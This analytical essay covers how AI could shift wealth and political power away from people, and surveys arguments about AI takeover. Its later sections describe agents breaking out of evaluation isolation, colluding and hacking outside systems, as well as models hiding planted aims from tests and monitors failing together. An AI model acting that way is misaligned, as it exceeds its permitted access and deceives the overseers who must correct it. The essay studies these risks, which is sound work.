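Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AIs now have reason to attack each other first, and that many small, profitable trades would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. To make those trades possible, they want AIs to be able to make contracts, own property and sue. When a reader asked whether AIs with these rights would soon own everything, one of them replied that much depends on whether people keep an advantage in producing some goods. But people can have such an advantage and still earn a very low wage, as the example of the 50-cent consultation showed.

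The growth rates from the two families show how ownership could shift. Suppose people start with 99 per cent of all capital and AIs with 1 per cent, and both earn 20 per cent a year. People reinvest half of their income, while AIs reinvest nine tenths. AIs then own half of all capital after about 65 years, and people own only 1 per cent after about 130 years. This happens without any theft, and people's own capital has grown nearly 500-fold by the time their share falls to half.

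The rates are invented, but the human share of wealth shrinks whenever AIs save more than people or earn higher returns. Some families could match the AIs by living very frugally, and they would then hold most of the wealth that people still owned. Trammell and Patel show that the most patient investors tend to end up with most of the wealth, and their argument does not depend on those investors being human. In a comment on their essay, Kulveit adds that rapid change keeps creating new kinds of capital and that AIs will be the first to know which are worth buying. Small savers are at a similar disadvantage today when the fastest-growing companies are private.

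A law against AI ownership would not necessarily prevent this. The foundation Kulveit imagined, whose AI managers reinvest everything, would grow in the same way even though no AI owned it. American foundations must generally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year. With returns of 20 per cent, a foundation that spent the minimum would still grow by 15 per cent a year, faster than the wealth of the people in the example.

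Having a smaller share of a much larger economy hurts people mainly when they need something that machines cannot make more of, such as land. If the price of land rises as fast as the world's total wealth, people's entire capital could buy only about half as much land after 65 years as at the start, and about a hundredth as much after 130 years. People who already own their land could stay on it as long as they never had to sell it and nobody took it.

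Taxes could slow the shift or speed it up. Several economists who replied to Trammell and Patel preferred to tax consumption, because that discourages investment less. Mowshowitz objects that such taxes fall on people and not on AIs. In the example, an annual tax of about 7 per cent on AIs' capital would keep both shares constant, but only if the government could make the AIs pay.

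## Whether people lose political influence when their work is not needed

Once wages buy little, most people will depend on the government to tax the machines and share out the proceeds. Governments have so far had practical reasons to look after the people they govern. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could remove those reasons even if every AI system does what its operators ask.

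Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which people get institutions to serve their interests. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence because institutions cannot run without them. For example, a café sells coffee to its neighbours because they have wages to spend, and they have wages because employers need their work. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence does more than voting to make institutions serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

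AI could end the dependence on people in the economy, in culture and in the state. In the economy, AI would replace people first as workers and then, once they earn nothing, as customers. In culture, ideas have always needed people to spread them, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If AI systems write and recommend most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading whatever it does to its human followers. States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even a dictator has to find people willing to staff the secret police.

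Losing influence in one of the three domains can make it harder for people to keep it in the others. Voters could demand laws that protect jobs, for example, but companies that grow rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against such laws and on winning over the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. Weaker laws then make these companies richer still. People's loss of influence could become permanent, because they might not have the income, armed force or hold over public opinion needed to reverse it.

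In the milder version of the argument, people have more goods than today, but most of the economy serves purposes they did not choose. In the harsher version, they can no longer afford enough land and energy, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### From taxes on wages to a state that depends on AI firms

According to *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, corporate taxes in 2022 brought in only 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Most of the rest comes from taxes on what people earn and spend. The argument is that if AI does most of the work, people will earn and spend less, and governments will have to raise more from AI companies.

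If people's work is not needed, governments have less financial reason to educate them. A government that educates a child today gets some of the money back when she later pays income tax. If she will never earn anything, her schooling only costs money, while a power station for a data centre still pays for itself. Drago and Laine accept that parents may always prefer human teachers, but they worry that nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

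The companies' bargaining position also improves. Suppose five AI companies pay half of all taxes, in equal shares. If one moved abroad, the government would lose a tenth of its tax revenue, so ministers would listen carefully to its complaints about a new law. A million unemployed citizens could not apply the same pressure by threatening to leave, because their departure would save the government money.

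The government might then pay every citizen an income, which would prevent poverty but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Duvenaud expects many to become full-time campaigners, because they could get ahead only by lobbying for a bigger payment. Officials would find this a nuisance and have a reason to reduce the public's influence.

A government that needed its people for nothing else would still need them to use force. Soldiers and police officers come from the population and can refuse an order to fire on it. In Duvenaud's account, the hard part of a coup today is persuading enough commanders and soldiers to go along. With an army of robots, a few people with administrator access might be enough to carry one out.

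Elections could continue throughout. The ministers who won them would ask AI systems what the law is and how to change it, and the police would use AI to predict protests and stop them early.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the claim that a government will obey a company because it relies on that company's taxes. A company that pays a tenth of the budget still needs land, electricity and courts that protect its property, and the government controls all of these. The government could also nationalise the company's data centres, which would end its dependence on the company without making it depend on citizens again.

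### What oil states show

Drago and Laine take their title from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up badly governed. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government lives mainly on income from such resources. About 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's state revenue comes from oil, and about a third of the Democratic Republic of the Congo's comes from mining. Drago and Laine write that the intelligence curse is taking hold when the revenue of ordinary rich countries begins to resemble that of rentier states.

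Norway is the obvious counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil and is one of the richest and happiest countries in the world. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the government took a large part in producing the oil and taxed it heavily. Norway's oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil, but its success was not assured. NUPI's *Public brainpower critical for managing natural resources* reports a finding that Norway seemed in some ways to be heading toward corruption in its early oil years, under the influence of powerful figures in the security sector. PESD, an energy research programme at Stanford, calls the history messy, but found that Norway's institutions could restrain the state oil company, Statoil,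 at a few key moments.

Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for today's democracies, whose institutions would already be in place when AI arrived. However, Norway still needed its people, who went on working in other industries, paying taxes and serving in the army. Its history shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, which is easier than surviving the end of paid work.

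The monarchies of the Persian Gulf are closer to what Drago and Laine fear, but they do not fit the simplest version of the theory. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which supports taxing AI companies early, claims that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to care for them. That is hard to reconcile with Eibl and Hertog's finding, which Drago and Laine discuss, that Gulf rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt built welfare states, most clearly in Oman. Citizens there gained material security but no power to remove their rulers, which resembles the milder kind of disempowerment.

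The Gulf, like the plantations of the American South, is a case of people whose work is needed but who have little power. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, yet the citizens get the subsidies and the secure government jobs, and the state can deport the foreigners. The rulers look after the people whose loyalty they need. North Korea also depends on its people's labour, and Duvenaud himself cites it as a country where they have almost no say. Nearly everybody's work was necessary in farming societies, and almost all of those societies were rigid hierarchies.

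These cases do not refute Duvenaud's more careful claim that Western states have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the best way to produce growth. On this account, people gained political rights when states began to need educated workers who could move, invent and trade. AI would remove the advantage of freedom, and a government that denied its citizens schooling and the vote might be as rich and well armed as one that provided both.

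Pensioners do well today although nobody needs their work, but they have a working majority on their side. Full automation would remove that majority.

Drago and Laine do not expect the Gulf bargain to last under AI. A ruler who bought off the public can return to repression once he feels safe, and with constant surveillance and cheap armed drones, that might happen very soon. If they are right, citizens should worry more about automating the police and the army than about automating office work. A country could automate most paid work and still require its soldiers to be human.

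### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is a single overwhelming event, such as a sudden AI takeover. In an accumulative catastrophe, as Kulveit and colleagues quote her, smaller harms from AI wear down economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her distinction affects how one classifies unemployment. If only decisive events count, a jobless rate of 10 per cent causes misery but does not change existential risk. On the accumulative view, it may also drain public budgets and destroy trust in government, so that a later shock, such as a cyberattack on the power grid, does lasting damage to a society that could once have recovered. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path,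 in which AI displaces workers until people cannot afford to survive. It places much of the remedy late in that path, in managing how society adopts AI and meeting people's basic needs. People who hold the transition view already recommend both, for other reasons.

Gradual disempowerment needs no triggering event, and the economy might boom throughout. But Duvenaud thinks that gradual and sudden disempowerment would probably combine in practice. In his account, people would first lose touch with state institutions, and then a coup or something equally fast would complete the process.

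*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, points out that accounts like theirs assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That seems a bigger problem for Kasirzadeh than for Kulveit. A society that is falling apart may stop paying for data centres, so the early harms would slow the technology that causes them, whereas an economic boom would speed it up.

According to Wiblin's summary of the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, even if people survive. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50 per cent chance of people gradually ceding control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. Neither figure comes from a calculation that others could check.

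### How far up the loss would reach

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Tom Davidson accepts much of the argument as it applies to ordinary people. He agrees that states could lose their reason to serve citizens, and that power could pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. He doubts that those few would lose power too. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks a few dozen people control them. If alignment is solved, each of those people can ask a truthful, superintelligent adviser where things are heading. Davidson cannot see why they would compete so fiercely, or drift so far, that they all lost power.

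He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment has been solved is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Someone who gave misaligned AI a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore give this future about a 2 per cent chance. This guess covers only the case in which everyone loses power, but most people would also lose control if a few hundred others permanently controlled the world.

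One of the paper's authors objected in the comments that the question should be whether the risk is plausible enough to deserve attention, and Davidson changed his wording. The same author could easily imagine powerful people giving up their power. For example, a ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting his AI do as it likes afterwards. Anyone who refused the bargain would have to compete in the meantime with people who had accepted it.

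Kulveit replied that the person at the top of a large organisation often serves it more than he directs it. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in the 13th century. The king then had a lot of say in the taxes and could spend the money, but today the authority is his only in name. Kulveit assumes that a government's AI systems will likewise serve the institution rather than its nominal leader.

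Another reader answered that kings did not give up power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. By this analogy, AI systems would take some countries by force and the rest would then surrender, which is much closer to an ordinary takeover. The change in Britain did begin with force, as this reader says, but it ended more as Kulveit describes, since no modern British monarch has tried to take the revenue back.

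Kulveit and Davidson also disagree about how much narrow alignment, meaning AI systems that do what their developers want, would help. Kulveit thinks people could be disempowered even with such systems. Davidson thinks disempowerment would then be much less worrying than power-seeking AI. In his strongest version of the paper's case, the systems are not quite aligned. They never seize power, but they keep most of what they produce for their own purposes while people persuade themselves that this is fine. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but he doubts that such a half-aligned state could last, because millions of AI researchers would be working on alignment the whole time.

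### Votes, savings and honest advisers

Elections can protect people whose work is not needed only if officials and soldiers carry out what voters decide and voters make up their own minds. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites experiments by Bai and colleagues in which conversations with AI changed people's voting preferences on contested issues. It also warns that people who let AI form their opinions may become worse at forming their own.

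But persuasion by AI does not necessarily favour AI. The reader who brought up the kings imagines that groups on humanity's side pay for only 1 per cent of the AI systems that produce content. If that is enough to make their material about as engaging as everyone else's, the reader argues, people will choose whichever message they prefer. Davidson similarly thinks that people with money will keep deciding what kind of culture sells. Kulveit, who thinks AI could change what customers want, replies that people with almost no money already influence some of the richest people in America through anonymous social media accounts.

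Owning shares could replace wages as a source of independence. Davidson suggests that the state give everyone capital once and legally require them to invest it and spend only the interest. People would then not depend on the government's budget each year. Kulveit repeats that property rights depend on the state to enforce them, and Davidson asks how that differs from today.

Duvenaud answers in the 80,000 Hours interview that people without wages could not recover from losing their savings. He also recalls that English aristocrats owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Davidson expects AI advisers to prevent such mistakes by investing on people's behalf. Their advice may well produce good returns, but it cannot protect people from a government that keeps the money. Similarly, a 3 per cent return on Norway's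 fund would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, but only while Norwegians control the parliament that controls the fund.

Duvenaud calls honest AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. They could warn people against a harmful movement or a dangerous law long before its effects showed. But he doubts that governments would let everyone have them. An adviser loyal to its user would help her organise a very effective protest, so a government might keep fully loyal AI for itself and allow the public only restricted versions. Companies might not want to sell honest advisers either. Davidson tries to defend the paper's conclusion by imagining that customers prefer AI that flatters them and their political side, and that developers stop offering anything else. He is not persuaded, because company employees would still have good reason to want the truth.

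Even good warnings might not be enough. Before the First World War, many people could see the danger, and their efforts to protect themselves helped cause the war. Davidson replies that only a few states and companies would have to agree, and that AI could help them do so. But he also lists many obstacles, including mutual hatred and the fact that one country will not let another's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to trust it.

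His case for waiting is that people can study a gradual problem as it develops. In a few years they will understand it much better and have capable AI to help them, whereas they have to prepare for a sudden takeover before it happens. This is a reasonable way to divide research time, but it assumes that people will still be able to act on what they learn. Duvenaud sees a race between two trends. People now have a lot of influence but are bad at coordinating, and later they may have the tools to coordinate but little influence left.

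### Whether handing over decisions is a loss

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. He says that humans are selfish, narrow-minded and often incompetent, that aligned AI might do better in all three respects, and that refusing to hand decisions over to it could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

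Patients who let a better surgeon operate have lost nothing they wanted, and the same could be true of a country that lets AI run its power grid. Politics is harder because citizens want different things. Kulveit asks whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it were aligned to the state as an institution, humans would end up signing decisions they do not make. If it were aligned to the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship. Davidson proposes instead to give every citizen an AI that represents her political interests. That would answer Kulveit, provided the government allows such advisers and has to listen to them.

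Much also depends on whether people can take back decisions they have delegated to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that this is a matter of practical ability rather than legal right. A hospital may be entitled to switch off its AI but unable to do so because nobody there remembers how to do the work. Doctors who had used AI for 12 weeks to help find bowel growths found 21 per cent fewer when they worked without it, according to a study cited in *The enrichment paradox* (2026).

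Several recent papers model this dependence mathematically. In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), reliance on an adviser grows with every message that encourages it and fades when the encouragement stops. A driver, for example, gets good directions for a year, stops checking them and eventually could not find the way alone, although she never changed her mind about where to go. Suppose that each month she hands over 5 per cent of the decisions she still makes herself and takes back 1 per cent of those she has already handed over. Her reliance then settles where the two flows are equal:

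0.05 × (1 − reliance) = 0.01 × reliance

The adviser ends up making five sixths of her decisions, or 83 per cent.

*The enrichment paradox* models skills that fade without practice and that people need some remaining skill to relearn. In the model, people stay independent until AI ability reaches a threshold of about 0.85 on the model's scale. Above it, their own ability collapses and recovers extremely slowly. Occasional AI failures help because they force people to practise. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) also finds that delegation can bring gains at first and losses later.

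These results follow from assumptions about how individuals learn, and nobody has shown that the same thresholds exist for governments. An institution can take precautions that a driver will not bother with, such as training staff who work without AI, keeping a separate backup system and rehearsing the switch. Davidson's handover looks much less risky with these precautions, but they cost money, and a government hurrying to keep up with its rivals will be tempted to drop them.

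The two sides also disagree about values. Duvenaud imagines a family living in great comfort on an acre of land when the same land and energy could run millions of digital minds that seem more deserving. The rest of society might come to see the family as criminally wasteful. Someone who cares equally about all minds, and believes the digital minds would have good lives, might agree. Whether that future is a catastrophe depends partly on whether the digital minds feel anything at all, and political influence over AI firms cannot settle that question.

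### Signs that would count for or against

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have. Economic measures could include the share of GDP that goes to AI and the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Political measures could include how complex laws have become and how much AI contributes to writing them. These would measure how much people had delegated, but not whether they were getting what they wanted, which is what Kulveit and Davidson disagree about.

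*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests a more direct comparison, between the choices people make with AI and those they make without it. It looks for signs in real conversations that relying on AI is weakening people's grasp of facts or values, and it expects workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams made choices that people working without AI would reject, and still outcompeted them, that would be a small-scale example of the paper's mechanism. If the teams made the choices people would have made with more time, Davidson's optimism would seem better justified.

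For states, the best evidence would come from governments that stopped needing a group of people for one purpose but still needed them for another. Historians could compare countries that ended conscription with similar countries that kept it, and check whether ordinary people lost benefits or rights once the army no longer needed them. Oil states offer another test when falling prices suddenly force a government to tax its citizens. On Drago and Laine's theory, the government should then start to give them more say. If it can raise the taxes without doing so, the link between paying for a government and controlling it is weaker than they and Kulveit suppose.

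## Whether AI systems would take control, and whether people would survive it

A takeover requires AI systems with their own aims, whereas gradual disempowerment could happen even if the systems obeyed their operators. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any superintelligence that companies build with present methods to take over. Boaz Barak thinks a takeover is less likely but does not rule it out.

### The argument in four premises

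1. AI that can do nearly all human work can also plan, persuade people and acquire resources.
2. Competition pushes companies and governments to give such AI access to important systems and to let it act without asking.
3. Its aims may differ from what its developers intended, in ways that tests miss.
4. Correction fails because people depend on the AI by the time they notice, or because the AI can resist.

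Anyone who accepts all four premises should expect AI to end up in control unless people act to prevent it. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* states that condition explicitly, since such an argument is meant to help people decide whether to act. Someone can therefore accept every premise and still expect no takeover, because they expect people to prevent it.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's story of Sable, a single AI becomes clever enough to escape, and competition between companies matters less. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak finds a slower story more realistic. In that story, from *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, each generation of AI helps to build and align the next. The systems become more powerful and less trustworthy, until the fourth generation deliberately makes the fifth even less aligned. This version does not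 depend on a sudden leap in ability, and its companies and security agencies behave much as real ones might.

### Whether ability brings power

The economist Jakub Growiec concludes that automating all tasks implies an AI takeover almost by definition, because "all tasks" includes managerial, political and strategic decisions. He notes that respondents to AI surveys expect all labour to be automated much later than they expect machines to be able to match humans at every task. He suspects that some of them choose a distant date because they are reluctant to admit that a takeover is possible.

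But voting and owning shares are not paid tasks, so people could keep doing both even if machines did every job. Many economists of transformative AI assume roughly this. Mowshowitz's conclusion that Citrini's memo implies a takeover depends on the stronger claim that such capable systems end up in control by default.

Yudkowsky and Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives a different reason in *The Problem*. The chess program Stockfish has no human-like desires, but it tries to win whatever its opponent does and changes its plan when blocked. An AI running a large engineering project for a year would need the same persistence, because events would keep upsetting its plans. A person who tried to switch it off or give it a new goal would be one more obstacle. Money, computing power and influence would help it with almost any goal.

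A building contractor can be persistent and still stop work when the client cancels the job. MIRI would answer that developers do not know how to reliably make an AI willing to stop. If so, the danger comes from persistence combined with the wrong aims, and better planning alone does not create it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that a capable AI is not necessarily a powerful one. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that people became powerful mainly through their technology, and that AI will add to what people can do. An engineer today has much the same brain as a hunter of 10,000 years ago, but with machines she can move a mountain. On this view, an AI in a data centre has little power until somebody gives it tools, money or authority, and the people who oppose it will have AI as well.

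The distinction is sound, and it makes much of the dispute about what access people will give AI systems. It is less useful when a system can take access without permission. For example, a program that breaks into another company's computers gains some power that nobody gave it.

An essay in the magazine Noema calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, partly because of the physical limits it would have to overcome. Chips fail, power stations need fuel, and people currently do the mining, repairs and deliveries, so an AI that killed everyone would soon stop running. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden extinction in the next few years, but it would no longer apply under full automation, when machines would do the repairs. It is also a weaker argument against loss of control, because an AI with money could pay people to keep the power stations running.

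MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, and so do about two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that their technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, because experiments would still take time. If a project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of experiments, even infinitely fast thinking only shortens it from 100 days to 10. But MIRI argues that such minds would plan as carefully as designers of space probes do, and so would need few experiments. They might also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which they could test quickly.

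Such planning would shorten the delays without removing them. Engineers can calculate a space probe's path because they know the laws of motion very well. Nobody understands human politics or biology nearly as well, so an AI planning a takeover would have to experiment in places where people might notice.

### Whether AI would rapidly improve itself

The time people have to respond depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. MIRI expects human-level systems to lead quickly to superintelligence. In the board game Go, computers went within a year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing a match to the best. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

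The size of the feedback decides whether the process sustains itself. Suppose researchers make AI 10 per cent better, and the better AI then helps to produce a further improvement *k* times as large, and so on. If *k* is less than 1, the total is

10% ÷ (1 − *k*)

If *k* is one half, the first improvement eventually grows to 20 per cent, and the process then stops until people or new computing power restart it. If *k* is 1 or more, each round of improvement is at least as large as the one before, and progress no longer depends on outside help.

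A laboratory's AI could therefore do most of the programming while *k* stayed below 1. If experiments must wait for scarce chips, faster programming mainly lengthens the queue of experiments. Evidence that AI does a growing share of research would show that the feedback exists, but judging its strength would also require knowing how much sooner the next improvement arrives because of AI's work.

One reader of *The Problem* objected that its conclusions effectively rely on very fast progress. If researchers had, say, three years to work with systems close to human ability, they could study the dangerous behaviour directly and use the systems to help. The reader would have accepted a more moderate conclusion, that AI seems extremely dangerous and that people's survival is uncertain. That conclusion follows from much weaker premises, because three years would help only if people used them well.

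Barak describes self-improvement as a continuous process in which misalignment either grows or shrinks, since it is unlikely to stay the same. If misalignment grew by 10 per cent with each generation of AI, it would be almost seven times as large after 20 generations, whereas if it shrank by 10 per cent, about an eighth would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink by working hard with methods they already have, but he says this remains to be seen.

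### Whether people would hand over control

Growiec argues that competition would make people hand over decisions as well as work to machines. If a firm automates everything except its chief executive, she slows the firm down, because the machines must wait for her decisions. A rival that has also automated its chief executive may then drive the firm out of the market.

AI companies already describe a similar pressure. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took Coxon's worry seriously and accepted that progress should be slower, but said that competition kept him from slowing down alone. If he can't do so, the manager of an insurance company probably can't either.

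Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to reward caution as well. In the self-driving car business, Waymo has grown, while Cruise, which had a worse safety record, has closed its robotaxi service. They think companies will test a system in minor roles before they trust it with important ones, and that many future jobs will consist of controlling AI. A company can also limit each system to the access its task requires, log its actions and build in automatic cut-offs. These precautions are ordinary in computer security, and none requires understanding how the AI works inside.

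In May 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation held a debate on this view and a competing forecast of rapid upheaval. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes the question as whether AI will upend global power within a few years or reshape industries over a generation. The slower pace would give companies time to learn which systems they can trust with which tasks.

The example of cars suggests that competition favours caution when failures are visible and can be punished. After a crash, everyone can see what happened, the victims can sue, and regulators can withdraw a permit. But an AI chief executive whose aims are slightly wrong might produce excellent results for years, and its owners would have no reason to limit it. Trials in minor roles catch a system that is incompetent or careless, but they may not catch one that behaves well only while it has little power.

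### Whether tests would reveal the wrong aims

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* explains that during training, an automatic process slightly adjusts billions of numbers in an AI after each answer, depending on whether they made the right answer more likely. Developers do not write the AI's aims into it directly. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant without knowing much about DNA. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that, as a result, developers have very little ability to make an AI care about good things.

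Human evolution is MIRI's main example of training that produces the wrong aim. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which once led them to nourishing food and now leads them to junk food. Many AI developers similarly train models to give answers that human raters like. This training can teach a model to flatter, and it stops working when people can no longer tell whether an answer is good.

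The analogy between machine learning and evolution has limits. MIRI itself notes that machine learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also examine a model, retrain it and test it again, whereas evolution had no designer to check what people came to want.

MIRI thinks such checks would fail for a capable AI with the wrong aims, which could behave well until it had a real chance to seize control. Nobody can safely test it by offering that chance, and a harmless test may not reveal what it would do. Similarly, you can't find out whether someone would abuse great power by giving her power in a board game while she knows you are watching. In "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), Anthropic researchers gave a model secret instructions during training, and it kept them secret during evaluations. It also reasoned, though not very competently, about when to lie so that its developers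 would release it. Because the researchers planted the instructions, the experiment shows that tests can miss a hidden aim, but not that ordinary training produces one.

Barak has not seen hidden aims of this kind in practice. He calls the failures he does see "bounded misalignment", because they stay connected to the task. He adds that current models can already make long plans. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long.

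If misalignment stays bounded, AI can help supervise AI. If one monitoring system catches 70 per cent of dangerous actions, three that fail independently would together catch 97 per cent. But if all three shared a hidden aim with the system they monitored, they might catch nothing. Barak expects testing for hidden aims to become harder, so he wants developers to watch for them throughout training, before a model is good at concealing them.

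Barak's evidence comes from existing systems, whereas MIRI's argument is about systems that have not been built yet. Both would expect models to behave well at first, so good behaviour favours Barak only slightly. It would count for more if developers could look for aims inside a model, without relying on its behaviour when it may detect that they are testing it.

### What the break-ins of 2026 show

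The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.

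According to Acemoglu (2026), in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the break-in was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Anthropic's agents also broke into outside systems, which the company attributed to "recklessness", meaning that the models were willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

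Acemoglu blames these incidents on the way laboratories train their models, not on superintelligence getting out of hand. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well on some measure, pushes it to maximise user approval, completed tasks or test results. None of these measures is quite what people want, so models learn to cheat, flatter and sound too confident. Acemoglu calls the result "distorted intelligence". He compares the AI in the Hugging Face attack to a car with an impressive engine whose steering and brakes do not work. The usual interpretation, he writes, is of a supercar that wants to take the wheel from an inferior driver.

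He also suspects that each round of training for a particular skill changes the whole model and may make it worse at other tasks. Laboratories would then be building a "brittle house of cards" that fails more often as people demand more of it. Acemoglu says nobody can be sure of this because the models are too complex and opaque.

His diagnosis supports one premise of the takeover argument, that training gives models aims their developers did not intend. The house of cards comparison is an objection to another premise, that AI will be capable enough to take control, because a system that keeps collapsing could not carry out a long plan. The geometry result weakens that objection somewhat, though success in mathematics does not show that the same model would be reliable elsewhere.

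In his reply in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Gans (2026) rejects the choice between the two diagnoses. He argues that an AI can be "super AND distorted", and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared this combination. The hypothetical machine that turns the world into paperclips, for example, is extremely capable and does what its metric rewards. Gans agrees that human choices shape a model's objectives, since people decide what training rewards, and he seems clearly right about this. A system with a flawed objective is more dangerous if it is highly capable, and it can cause harm without intending to.

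The two also disagree about remedies. Acemoglu wants simpler metrics and applications confined to one field, such as legal work, so that a model optimizing for its score there cannot cause wider trouble. Gans objects that such restrictions would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. He admits to a bias, because strict rules would probably have prevented his own AI start-up. He would rather deal with problems after they occur, as people have learned to do with one another's distortions.

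Acemoglu's remedy would not have been enough by itself in July, because the harm came from work in a narrow field, finding weaknesses in computer systems. Gans's approach worked in that Hugging Face survived and OpenAI could investigate. But people can manage one another's faults afterwards partly because no single person is much stronger than everyone else or can make a thousand copies of himself overnight. If an AI takeover succeeded, no one would be in a position to learn from it.

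The incidents show that AI systems can gain access nobody gave them, and can cooperate to do it, but not that they have lasting aims of their own, because the agents were apparently still trying to do well in the test. That fits the bounded misalignment Barak described in an essay published three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. His hope that AI can supervise AI looks a little less secure, because hundreds of agents that should have had no contact worked together. But they were attempting the same evaluation, and a monitor with different instructions might still have reported them.

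### Whether people could still correct a mistake

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the company took a week to connect the attack with them. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It then moved to contain them. A week was soon enough for these agents, but if a more capable system and each of its copies could copy themselves once a day, one copy would become 128 in the same time.

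MIRI gives two further reasons why correction might come too late. A superintelligence would hide its abilities, or make itself indispensable, until it could win. And the more the economy relies on AI, the more it costs to switch AI off, even if everybody knows about the danger. One careful company also cannot help much by stopping, because less careful ones can carry on.

Brookings wrote in 2025 that companies were not very close to building AI that could threaten people, though it accepted that the danger must eventually be faced. Noema's essay predicts several natural checkpoints on the way to any rogue superintelligence, where researchers can deal with practical problems before they grow. The break-ins of 2026 could serve as one of these checkpoints. The heads of the largest laboratories responded by calling to "pace" the frontier, so a visible failure did change what they said in public.

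How reassuring this is depends on whether dangerous systems first fail in small, visible ways. Reckless agents do, because they act before they are strong enough to get away with it. A patient AI that hid its aims might give no such warning. Most current evidence concerns reckless behaviour, which developers could reduce by punishing it in training. MIRI worries that this might also teach a model to conceal its plans, which would improve its later test results without making it safer.

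### From loss of control to extinction

An AI could take control without killing anybody, but *The Problem* gives three reasons to think that it would kill people. First, people need land, energy, food and water, and an AI could use the same land and energy for its own purposes. Second, people are potential rivals, because they could build another superintelligence with different aims. Third, machines that copied themselves across the planet might make it too hot or too polluted for life within months, even if the AI had no interest in people. MIRI compares people in this last case to crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without hating it.

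Preventing competition is a weaker motive for an AI to kill people than it looks. An AI strong enough to kill everyone could probably take away their advanced chips instead, and without chips they could not build a competitor. Killing people might still be surer or easier, but an AI that depended on human workers to run its power stations would have a strong reason to take the chips and leave people alive.

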